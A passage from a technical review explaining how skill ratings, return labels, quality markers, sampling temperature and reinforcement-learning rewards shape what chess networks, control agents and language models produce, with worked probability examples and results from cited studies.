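Retraining also taught each copy of the output layer what problem to attend to, and a weak player may miss exactly that. Each copy learned from positions in which the best move dealt with one particular concept, such as a threatened piece on a certain square, and the low-rated move did not. When Jiao and colleagues tested the copies on positions involving other concepts, the copies did worse on average than the original layer in every rating band but the lowest. No single copy turned the imitation novice into a good player. A useful further test would measure how well such a layer performs on the encoder's features alone, before the rating is added. If it scored close to 83%, the recovery would reveal little about what the rest of the network retains at low ratings.

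The feature experiment is less open to this objection because it leaves the output layer unchanged. Its gain in the lowest band, from 14.4% to 42.7%, is smaller but still far larger than the gain from random features. It also relied on someone choosing the relevant concept in advance.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) suggests that the rating affects more than the last step. Litman examined Maia-3, a successor with eight layers of 16 attention heads, which carry information between squares. He removed each head in turn, measured how much the score of a given move changed, and calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, this average depth increased for every kind of move tested, with the largest increase, 0.88 layers, for knight moves that attack the king and queen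 at once. One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two deeper heads, which seem to specialize in the geometry of knight moves, became four to eight times more influential.

The two studies are compatible. Jiao and colleagues state that repairing the output layer does not show where the network adapts to the rating. At a low rating, Maia may represent all the basic facts of the position but do less of the further computation that turns them into a good move. If so, it is clear what it means for Maia to "have" knowledge of a fact like an undefended knight, but less clear what it means for the answer to a calculation that Maia only carries out at high ratings. For simple facts about the board, there is good evidence that skill conditioning changes the use of knowledge more than its presence, but this is untested for the results of longer calculations.

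### Language models told to act as novices

Jiao and colleagues also leave open whether language models work the same way. One obstacle is that asking a language model to be a novice often fails to make it perform like one. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models questions from medical, English and mathematics exams, with system prompts such as "You are a weak student with low-level math proficiency." Accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on SAT mathematics fell from 92.4% to 91.4%, while GPT-4.1's score on SAT reading and writing rose from 88.8% with no role to 91.5% as a weak student. An, Wang and colleagues (2026) got similar results with 379 SAT algebra questions in *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*. Three models were each asked to play five students, including one who had mastered little of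 the algebra, and scored between 96.8% and 100% in every case.

The contrast with Maia-2 is probably due to training. Maia-2's training penalizes it for playing too well at a low rating, while developers post-train assistants to give right answers. Li and colleagues' prompts also asked for a step-by-step solution, which may have led the models to solve the problem properly. Li and colleagues did not try showing the models examples of real students' errors, which might work better than a one-line description. An and colleagues got a realistic spread of scores, from 44.1% to 85.2%, only by having a separate program decide whether the student gets each question right. The program draws the result at random, based on what that student has mastered, and the language model then writes an explanation to match.

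Longer descriptions of a novice change what models say, but models still tend to slip out of the role. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines simulated pupils that teachers practise with. Each pupil had a detailed profile, including misconceptions to keep throughout the conversation. The researchers examined 130 conversations in which human raters had found at least one departure from the profile. In all three teaching scenarios, the most common departure was that the pupil knew too much. The researchers then replayed the teachers' remarks that had led to such slips. In a subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat slipped again 61.7% of the time when given the remark alone, and 90.0% of the time when its system prompt also contained the conversation so far. Because the researchers chose conversations that contained slips, these figures do not measure how often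 slips occur in ordinary use.

More capable models generally slipped out of role less often, perhaps because staying in role is a skill. This counts against the idea that a model can become too capable to play a novice. But GPT-5.5 slipped slightly more often in conversations when made to reason at length, perhaps because the extra reasoning led it back to the right answer.

Work on simulated students mostly assumes that the model still has the knowledge the student lacks. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models cannot "unknow" a method once they have learned it. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes removing the knowledge by further training. Neither argument is based on examining the internals of a model while it plays a novice.

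*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the chess probes, though it studies beliefs rather than skill. Llama 3.3 70B played people from the past, such as Darwin, while probes measured whether it internally represented statements as true or false. When given the role in a system prompt, the model always claimed the character's identity, but the probe scores for the period's false beliefs changed little. Further training on 300 answers in character shifted these scores by only 0.05, on a scale from 0 (typical of false statements) to 1 (typical of true ones), and the model defended the beliefs just 14% of the time when challenged. A more thorough method of character training shifted the scores by 0.12 and raised the rate of defence to 62%. As in Maia-2, the output changed far more than what the probes could read.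 Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds.

Prompts sometimes change a model's beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini normally seemed to accept a system prompt saying it was Qwen, a different company's model, and suggests that the effect may depend on how plausible the prompt is. A model's training gives it overwhelming evidence against Darwin's physics, but much less about which company's name it should give. A role may therefore leave well-learned knowledge in place, as the rating does in Maia-2, and still change what a model takes to be true where the evidence from its training is weaker.

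## Training on mixed results and asking for a high score

Maia-2's rating describes the player but doesn't specify the result of the game, since strong players also lose. Researchers who train agents to play games or control robots have tried labeling each attempt more directly, with the score it earned. The agent learns from recorded attempts of every quality, and its operator then asks it for a high score. This is a simple version of prompting for good work, because the label is a measured number and researchers can show mathematically when asking for a higher score will help.

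### Attempts labelled with their scores

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. The return of an attempt is its total reward, and the agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Most methods search for a policy with a high average return, and they can be unstable and hard to tune. Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate recorded attempts, is simpler but copies the bad attempts too.

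Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, observed that a mediocre attempt is an ideal example of how to earn a mediocre return. They trained a network to predict each recorded action from the state and the return that followed. The agent then made new attempts with a high return as its target. Kumar and colleagues labelled these attempts with the returns the agent actually earned, added them to the data and trained the network again.

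When the agent learned from a fixed set of recordings of a half-trained agent, labelling by return worked about as well as plain behaviour cloning. A version that labelled each action by its advantage, meaning how much better the attempt went than usual from that state, did better than the half-trained agent. Both versions did worse than the best reinforcement learning methods.

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to a GPT network, the type used for language models. They wrote each attempt as a repeating sequence of the return still to come, the state and the action, and trained the network to predict the actions. The operator writes the desired return at the start, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the operator requests 100 and the first reward is 30, the next request is for 70. Chen, Lu and colleagues compare the requested return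 to a prompt that selects a level of skill.

Their tests on simulated robots show when the request matters. The table gives average scores for three robots that run, hop or walk, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score.

| Recordings used for training | Behaviour cloning | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| One mediocre controller | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| An agent's whole practice history, up to a mediocre level | 22.9 | 62.0 |
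| Half a mediocre controller, half an expert | 58.7 | 100.8 |

Asking for a high return made no difference on average when all the recordings came from one mediocre controller. With mixed recordings, it allowed the agent to imitate the better ones. Cloning only the best tenth of the recordings gave similar averages in the first two rows (62.5 and 60.6), so on these tasks asking for a high return had about the same effect as discarding the poor attempts.

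Poor attempts are more useful when data are scarce. In all four Atari video games tested with 1% of the available recordings, the Decision Transformer beat a network trained to copy only the best tenth of them. In Breakout it scored 268 and the copying network scored 29, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. The Decision Transformer's Breakout score fell to 74 when it saw only the current step and not earlier ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues suggest that the earlier steps help it identify which policy produced a recording. This would resemble how Karvonen's chess model estimated players' strength.

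### How the request changes the agent's choices

Write s for the state, a for an action and g for the requested return. There are two ways to calculate how often a and g occur together in state s: P(g | s) × P(a | s, g), or P(a | s) × P(g | s, a). Setting them equal and dividing by P(g | s) gives

P(a | s, g) = P(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The first factor on the right is how often the recordings contain this action in this state. The fraction is how often the action led to the requested return, divided by how often that return followed from this state overall. An action that led to the return twice as often as usual becomes twice as likely as it was in the recordings. The formula for authors uses the same kind of conditioning, but with a clue about who is writing instead of a measured result.

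The effect can be strong, as a puzzle called Key-to-Door shows. An agent passes through three rooms and gets a reward at the door in the last room only if it has picked up the key in the first. Random movement succeeds 3.1% of the time. Chen, Lu and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 random attempts and asked it for success. It succeeded 94.6% of the time, by nearly the shortest route, while plain behaviour cloning succeeded 1.6% of the time. The formula gives a probability of zero to any action that gives up the last chance of getting the key, because success never follows it. A step towards the key may be only slightly more common in successful attempts than in others, but the agent benefits from such a shift at every step.

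Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when an agent of this kind earns what its operator requests. Even with unlimited data and a network that learned the recordings' statistics perfectly, they needed three conditions:

1. The requested return occurs in the data. From every starting point, at least a share α of the recorded attempts earned it.
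2. Outcomes are nearly deterministic. The chance that an action has anything other than its normal result is at most ε.
3. Requests are consistent. After each step, the new request equals the old one minus the reward just received.

If an attempt has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, then

requested return − average return earned ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

With no randomness, ε is zero and the agent earns exactly what its operator asks for. An operator who knows the best possible return and has recordings that reached it therefore gets the best possible policy. In ten-step attempts with a one in a thousand chance of a surprise at each step, the agent falls short by at most 0.4 out of a possible 10 if half the recordings earned the requested return. If only one in a thousand did, the limit is about 100, which guarantees nothing. The limit is looser for rarer returns because they are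 more likely to have come from luck.

### When the high score was luck

In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, an agent can choose a sure reward of 0.9 or a gamble that gives 1 with a 10% chance and nothing otherwise. The recorded attempts include both choices equally often, so their average reward is 0.5, and one attempt in twenty received 1.

If the operator asks for a reward of 1, the probability of the sure option becomes 0.5 × 0 / 0.05, which is zero, because that option never pays exactly 1. The probability of the gamble becomes 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05, which is one. The agent always gambles and earns 0.1 on average, a fifth of the average reward in the recordings. If the operator had asked for 0.9, the agent would have taken the sure reward every time.

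Sometimes no request can produce the best available result. In another of their examples, a good option succeeds 90% of the time but is chosen in only 10% of the recordings, while a bad option succeeds 10% of the time and is chosen in the other 90%. Each option therefore produces nine successes in every hundred recorded attempts, so an agent that imitates the successes chooses the good option half the time. Its success rate rises from 18% to 50%, but always choosing the good option would give 90%.

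### Good halves that stay apart

Return conditioning can also fail when luck plays no part. For example, some journeys in a set of recordings might start at home. Half of these go to the station, where the traveller always boards the wrong train. Other journeys start at the office, go to the same station and take the right train. Together, the recordings contain every step needed to get from home to the destination, but no single journey covers the whole route.

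If the operator asks for success from home, the agent has no successful journey from there to imitate. If the operator instead asks for failure, which did occur, the agent may reach the station but will then board the wrong train. Return conditioning gives the whole attempt one label, so a good first half followed by a bad second half counts as bad. Methods based on dynamic programming avoid this by working backwards. They first assign a high value to being at the station, because the right train leaves from it, and then to going there from home.

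A neural network might overcome this by generalizing, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested two return-conditioned networks on a simple navigation task. One received only its current position and did nearly as well as dynamic programming. The other, a Decision Transformer, failed completely because it also received the path taken so far. Every recorded path from that starting point continued past the turn that led to the goal, so the network did the same. A longer history had helped in Breakout, but here it limited the agent to following one kind of recording. The simpler network also failed when the researchers added recordings that led away from the useful route.

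Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, trace the failure to the consistency condition. In their method, the agent aims at every step for the highest return that any recording earned from its present state. At the station, it therefore aims for the destination, whatever return was requested at home. They proved that, in the ideal case, this method does at least as well as any consistent request. In the journey example it would succeed half the time, because nothing in the recordings from home favours the station. A version that looks more steps ahead can find the whole route. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still calls the difficulty of joining pieces of different attempts "the central limitation" of Decision Transformers.

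A lack of good examples can be as serious a problem as the inability to join them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded random walks around a goal that gave a reward of 1 per step and was surrounded by a larger ring that gave −1 per step. Most walks that reached the goal had spent more steps in the ring than at the goal, so few if any had a positive total reward, and the return-conditioned agents never learned to achieve one. The agents did well when the reward increased smoothly towards the goal. Dynamic programming scored higher on most of the standard benchmarks, but the Decision Transformer scored higher on one with only 25 human demonstrations, most of them good.

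### How much copying successes can gain

The agent in the gambling example earned a lower average reward than the attempts in its training data. This is consistent with *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026), which proved that copying only the successful attempts never makes a policy less successful. The operator asked for a score of exactly 1, and the agent achieved it in 10% of attempts, up from 5%. Its average reward fell because a score of exactly 1 was the wrong definition of success.

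Russo's theorem covers a wide range of methods, including a routine part of post-training in which developers sample many answers from a language model, keep the good ones and train the model on them. For a single choice, the proof takes a few lines. Let p(a) be the usual probability of option a, Q(a) its success rate, and V the average success rate. Among successful attempts, option a has a share of p(a) × Q(a) / V. A policy that chooses options in these proportions has the success rate

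Σ_a p(a) × Q(a)² / V = V + Var(Q) / V

where Var(Q) is the variance of the success rates across the options, weighted by how often the original policy chose them. As a proportion of V, the gain is therefore Var(Q) / V². Russo calls this quantity action-influence. It is zero when the choice makes no difference to success, and it can't be negative. In tasks with many steps, the chance of success from each state rises by at least this proportion.

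Training a policy to imitate only its successes can improve it very little. Suppose one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the original policy picks between them at random with equal probability. The second option then makes up 50.5% of the successes. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the improvement available from always choosing the second option. With enough data, anyone could see which option is better, but imitation only matches how often each one appears among the successes.

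The gain is modest even when skill differs widely. In the earlier example, where experts are right 90% of the time and everyone else 50%, training on only the right answers would raise the experts' share of the answers from 20% to 31%, and accuracy from 58% to about 62%. The gain is small because many right answers come from non-experts, which makes a right answer weak evidence of expertise.

Repetition can make small gains add up. In Russo's example, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better option by 1.02, so after about 230 rounds the policy would choose it 99% of the time. Russo also shows that REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, is equivalent to copying successes and collecting fresh attempts after every small adjustment. Progress can stall if the policy stops trying alternatives. The guarantee also assumes exact copying, which a network trained on limited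 data may not achieve.

More seriously, the label may measure something other than what the operator wants. Russo calls such a label a proxy reward and gives a faithful alternative for scores between 0 and 1, which is to count each attempt as a success with a probability equal to its score. In the gambling example, the sure option would then make up 90% of the successes, and copying them would raise the average reward from 0.5 to 0.82.

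Proxies can also help by separating good options from bad ones more sharply. In another of Russo's examples, a policy picks at random among 100 options. Ninety-nine are erratic and score 0.5 on average, with many results near 0 or 1. The last reliably scores about 0.9. If success means a score above 0.8, the reliable option succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical erratic one about 30%. Copying the successes then roughly triples how often the policy chooses the reliable option, while using the faithful label less than doubles it. If success instead requires a score above 0.99, the reliable option succeeds only about 1.5% of the time and a typical erratic one about 6%. Copying these successes makes the policy worse than picking at random.

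### Is "write an excellent answer" a request for a high return?

Asking a language model for excellent work is like asking an agent for a high return only where the model's training text carried signs of quality. Every action in an agent's recordings comes with a measured return. Most web pages have no such label, and even when a writer promises an excellent answer, the writer is not a neutral judge of it.

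The reweighting formula still applies, with the words of the prompt in place of g. Like a claim of expertise, a request for quality makes good answers more likely only if its words preceded good answers more often than bad ones in the training text. The name of a demanding journal might work better, because its editors reject weak papers. An assistant may also treat "write an excellent answer" as an instruction, for instance to give more detail, so an improvement does not prove that the words selected a better author. Experiments are needed to determine whether a label such as "world-class" helps.

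Near-determinism is the easiest of the three conditions for text to meet. Russo notes that when a model writes a word, the word is added to the text without any further element of chance. But luck can still affect the label. A forum post's votes depend on its timing and audience as well as its quality, and a joke may get more votes than a careful explanation. A prompt for "a post with 10,000 upvotes" might then select for jokes, much as a bar of 0.99 selects for erratic options.

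### Putting quality labels into the training text

Developers can supply the missing labels themselves. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models (124 million parameters) on text that a program had scored sentence by sentence, or line by line for code. They put a special marker before each segment to label it good or bad, so the models learned from both kinds. When generating text, the researchers put the "good" marker at the start. They compare the method to the Decision Transformer.

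In one experiment, a sentence counted as good if an automatic classifier rated it inoffensive. The average toxicity score of the models' output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with the markers. Removing bad documents also worked well, but in two of the three experiments it reduced general ability more than any other method. Introducing the markers earlier also helped. In an experiment on leaks of personal information, the leak score was 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half, and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth.

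The programs that labelled the training text also graded the output, so these scores show that the models learned what the labels measured, which can differ from quality. In the third experiment, "good" meant that a line of Python followed the language's official style guide. The models trained with markers wrote tidier code but solved fewer HumanEval problems than those with ordinary training. Tidiness is therefore a weak proxy for good code if the user mainly wants programs that work.

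Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested a label closer to what people mean by quality. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with a score from 0 to 5 for educational value before most documents. Putting "Quality Score: 5" before the test questions raised the average result on nine benchmarks from 46.6% to 47.0%, only 0.3 percentage points above the 46.7% scored by a model trained without labels.

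One possible reason is that Fan and colleagues started with high-quality text, so there may have been few differences in quality for the scores to reflect, as would be the case for the robots with recordings from a single controller. The benchmarks also test knowledge and reasoning that a small model may lack, whatever the label. And a page can be educational in style without being more accurate than other pages.

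Web addresses worked better than quality scores. A model that saw each document's address during training scored 47.8% without an address in the prompt and 48.3% with a suitable one. It needed 60 billion training tokens to match the ordinary model's final result after 100 billion. An address can reveal more than a single number, including a document's subject, audience and publisher. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) had earlier reported that addresses made training up to 33% faster, and that a suitable address in the prompt improved results and reduced harmful output. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gains from that paper's training schedule, though they used different data, models and tests.

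The advantage of web addresses appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) offers the explanation, based on experiments with artificial languages, that the benefit depends on how much the prompt reveals about the text's hidden source. A model that always saw a label in training may get less practice at inferring the source without one, so it can do worse than a model trained without labels when the prompt is short and unlabeled.

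### Asking for more than the data contain

An operator can also request a return higher than any in the recordings. The formula then gives no answer, because P(g | s, a) and P(g | s) are both zero, and the result depends on how the network generalizes. Sometimes it generalizes well. In the Atari game Seaquest, Chen, Lu and colleagues requested more than the best recorded return and still got a sensible response, which they take as evidence that the network can extrapolate. Kumar and colleagues also relied on generalization to reach higher returns, and warned that it might fail.

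AI safety researchers have debated an ambitious version of this request, in which someone prompts a language model with the heading of a research paper dated 2050 in the hope of getting results that nobody has found yet. One argument against relying on this is that imitation works mainly when the training data already come close to the requested output. A useful paper from 2050 would require a very large extrapolation from existing papers, compared with a small one for a paper from next year. The model might instead write what someone today would imagine a 2050 paper to be like, since text of that kind already exists.

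The argument also applies to results that are possible but very unlikely. If the model gives the requested success a chance of 1 in 32, it may be reached in fairly ordinary ways. If the chance is one in a million, a text that reports success may be more likely to have some strange explanation that is just as rare. For example, a text that announces a short proof of a famous conjecture is more likely to come from someone who is mistaken than from someone who has found one. Asking for the proof may then select for confident error, just as asking for a score of 1 selected the gamble.

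A model can still produce a rare result when the steps toward it are common. Any exact sequence of sunny and rainy days over a month is very unlikely, yet a model can easily continue a diary that records one, because each day is ordinary. The agent in Key-to-Door produced better routes than nearly all of its random recordings, because each step it needed was common and success made the useful steps stand out. A model has difficulty when the request needs a skill or discovery that is missing from the data and that it can't build from what it has learned.

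These limits apply to requests made after a model has been trained. Reinforcement learning can go further, because a lucky success in one round becomes a training example for the next, provided there is a reliable way to tell real successes from false ones. Sampling at a low temperature can also make a model perform better than the people it imitates, even when the prompt doesn't ask for quality.

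## Chess models that outplay the players they learned from

In chess, a model that nearly always chooses its most probable move, as it does at a low temperature, can outplay every player in its training data. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports this effect in Maia, the forerunner of Maia-2. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues trained nine versions, each on players of a different strength, and every version played better than the players it learned from. They compared the weakest version to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

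In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by training three networks of 50 million parameters to predict the text of Lichess games from 2023. The networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The training text contained moves and results but no ratings, and nobody gave the networks the rules. Each network played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, with Lichess ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140. It lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

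At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. They outplayed the players they learned from only at low temperatures. The third network, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not outplay the players it learned from.

### Why a vote can beat every voter

Suppose that k players wrote the training data, that each is equally likely to have made any given move, and that the network has learned their moves perfectly. In every position, its probability for a move is then the average of the players' probabilities. If R_i is the average reward that player i earns (the chance of winning after a move, for instance), the network's average reward at a temperature of one is

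R = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_k) / k ≤ the largest R_i

This holds because average reward is linear, which means a mixture of players earns the weighted average of their rewards. An average can't exceed its largest value, so the network can't beat the best player. More data would only make the network imitate the mixture more closely.

The temperature, τ, changes the probabilities before a move is drawn. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely move approaches one. That move has the most combined support among the players, so choosing it is in effect taking a vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best player if and only if always choosing the most probable move does.

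Whether the vote helps depends on how much the players' mistakes overlap. Suppose five players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time, and each has one mistake they play the rest of the time. If the five mistakes differ, the network gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 12%. If all five players make the same mistake, that mistake gets 60%. The table shows how often the network plays the best move.

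| The players' mistakes | Temperature 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 40% | 69% | 96% | 100% |
| Three players share one | 40% | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| Four players share one | 40% | 40% | 32% | 0% |
| All five share one | 40% | 31% | 16% | 0% |

The players are equally good in every row. When three of them share a mistake, its probability is 36% and the best move is still the most likely. When four share it, its probability rises to 48%, making it the most likely move, so at a low temperature the model plays it almost every time.

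Zhang and colleagues proved that low temperature helps in two simple cases. In one, a single player knows the best move but sometimes moves at random. In the other, each player plays perfectly in some positions and at random in the rest. Random errors are the easiest to outvote because they spread over every available move. Human errors are less random. Anderson and colleagues report that when a player made a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicted the exact blunder more than a quarter of the time.

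The vote matters most in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate 100 games by the network limited to 1000. In the same positions, the average chance of winning was 37.8% after moves drawn at a temperature of 1 and 40.0% after moves drawn at 0.001. The gain was modest in most positions but exceeded five points in some. The network also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time at the lower temperature, up from 22.6%. A single blunder can lose a game, so avoiding a few can help more than playing slightly better moves everywhere.

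### Why the third network did not improve on its sources

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that random errors would make a 1500-rated player play like a 1000-rated one, but would not make a 2000-rated player play like a 1500-rated one. If so, players rated 1500 share gaps in their knowledge that a vote among them can't fill.

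To check this, they took a million games from each training set and found the positions with more than 100 recorded moves. They measured the variety of moves in these positions by entropy, which is high when players spread their choices evenly and zero when everyone plays the same move. Average entropy was highest in the set limited to 1000 and lowest in the set limited to 1500, as their explanation predicts.

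This is weak evidence because the comparison covers only three sets of games and excludes most positions after the sixteenth move, since they occur only once. Entropy also rises when players choose among several good moves, so higher entropy does not necessarily mean more mistakes.

Network size is another possible explanation. Two networks with different rating limits both reached about 1500, which may be close to the most that 50 million parameters can achieve from lists of moves. The larger of Karvonen's networks was the same size and learned from stronger players, but its score against Stockfish suggests a rating of only about 1450, although the two rating scales may differ. Training a much larger network on the games limited to 1500 would help decide between the explanations.

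Zhang and colleagues also tested temperature outside chess and found that language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters did better at lower temperatures on a reading test based on Wikipedia articles.

### Better authors and fewer scattered errors

A prompt that selects a stronger author changes the mixture, while a lower temperature changes how the model samples from it. In the example with five different mistakes, suppose a prompt selects a player who finds the best move 60% of the time. At a temperature of one, the prompt raises the score from 40% to 60%. At a temperature near zero, the score is 100% with or without the prompt. An expert prompt may therefore seem useless in a low-temperature test even though it shifts the model towards a better author.

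The opposite can happen when most authors make the same mistake. If the most common answer on the internet is wrong, lowering the temperature makes a model repeat it more consistently. A prompt like Professor Smith's could help by giving more weight to authors who know better. But if even the best available author usually makes the mistake, neither the prompt nor a lower temperature removes it. In the last row of the table, the mistake stays at 60% whichever author is chosen.

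Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote also counted weaker models equally, which would lower its score even without shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more on their wrong answers. This may be because the mistakes that remain as models improve are the ones that many sources share.

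Similarly, a user can ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), reasoning makes a model's wrong answers less scattered, so voting works less well on the problems where scatter matters. But a reasoning model also makes fewer errors, so there are 2.7 times fewer such problems, and the two effects roughly cancel in overall accuracy.

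### Specialists who write about what they know

The proof that a network can't beat its best source at a temperature of one assumes that every expert is equally likely to be the author, whatever the input, but real writers choose their subjects. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption and distinguish three ways a model can outperform the experts it learned from: cancelling scattered errors, selecting the right specialist for each question, and combining knowledge that no single expert has.

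Selection can work even without a low temperature. A lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60%. If both write equally often about everything, a network that imitates them also scores 60%. If the specialist writes 80% of the text in each field, the network scores 78% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), more than either of them. This is the earlier formula for authors, with the question as the clue about who is writing.

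For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that this kind of gain requires

average of [(reward of a − reward of b) × (chance that a is writing − chance that b is writing)] > 0

The average is over test questions. The condition is that experts tend to write more about the questions they answer better than other people. People who comment most confidently on subjects they don't understand would break this condition.

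Abreu and colleagues tested all three routes with invented facts about fictional people and places, so that a pre-trained network could not have already learned the answers. Each simulated expert knew some facts and had false beliefs about others. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a network answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but close to 20% at temperature one. In the test of selection, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy was nearly perfect when there were many experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

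Combining different experts' knowledge was harder, as when a question required one expert's knowledge of where a person was born and another's of the language spoken there. A network with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guesses based on which names occur together. It got more than 60% right when it first wrote down the intermediate fact, here the birthplace, because this split an unfamiliar question into two, each of which some expert could answer.

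### Sharpening whole answers

Low temperature favors the more probable choices one word at a time, which can lead a model away from its most probable complete answer. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, while another leads to three different answers with a probability of 20% each. At a temperature of 0.25, the model picks the first opening only 16% of the time, because it compares the first opening's 40% with the second's combined 60%. If a program instead raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, it picks the first opening 84% of the time.

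Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this power sampling. They approximate it because an exact calculation would have to cover far too many possible answers. The model writes a block of text, then goes back to a random point and rewrites the text from there. A program compares the probabilities of the old and new versions to decide which to keep. These steps are repeated several times before the model writes the next block. The method generates about nine times as much text as ordinary answering, but needs no training and no information about which answers are right.

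The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, on a set of competition problems called MATH500 and on HumanEval. The last row shows results for the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% |

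Karan and Du conclude that base models can do much more than ordinary sampling reveals. However, sampling at a low temperature alone produced about three quarters of power sampling's improvement on both tests.

The remaining quarter may not need power sampling either. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that practical versions of the method do not come close to their target distribution. In effect, they search for high-probability text. On MATH500, with a related base model, a fast version scored 70.6%, while simply writing 16 answers in parallel and repeatedly keeping the most probable partial ones scored 70.0%.

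Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the intended distribution more closely. One assistant scored 78.4%, up from 75.4% at a low temperature, but a weaker assistant did worse than with the fast version. The base model ended up giving answers that were too short, because each added word lowers the probability of the whole text. High probability is therefore only a proxy for quality, and it works best in a model that already tends towards good answers.

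### What rewards add

Unlike sharpening, which can only strengthen the answer a model already favours, a reward can strengthen a less common one. If all five chess players share a mistake, the best move has a probability of 40% and sharpening drives it towards zero. But if a program can identify the best move, developers can train the network only on the attempts that the program marks as correct. In the ideal case, the network then plays the best move every time, because the reward provides information that the players' moves do not.

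Experiments on harder problems show the difference. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested models on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. A base model with 4 billion parameters solved 10.0% of them per attempt, and a copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 19.3%. Power sampling was not consistently better than always choosing the most probable word. On problems that a model usually gets wrong, its most probable answer may well be a mistake. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared sharpening with rewards for right answers, using reinforcement learning for both. On mathematics problems, sharpening gave three small models limited gains, while rewards for right answers gave them larger and more stable ones.

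It is less clear whether rewards teach new skills or make existing ones more reliable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues let the base model write each solution, but used the trained model's most probable word wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions changed about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Much of the benefit came from a few word choices, though each one also influenced everything the base model wrote afterwards.

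Making the base model begin with the single word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%. The word contains no mathematics, so it may have steered the model towards a more careful style of solution. Some of the gain could be noise, since the base model's score ranged from 8.2% to 10.3% in repeated runs. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking a step, but forcing that word at fixed kinds of places cut the base model's score to 4.5%.

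With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of problems at least once and the trained model solved 61.4%. This suggests that the training mostly increased the frequency of solutions the base model could already find. The comparison somewhat favors the base model, because AIME answers are whole numbers below 1000 and some successes may be lucky guesses. A user would also need a way to recognize the right answer among hundreds of attempts.

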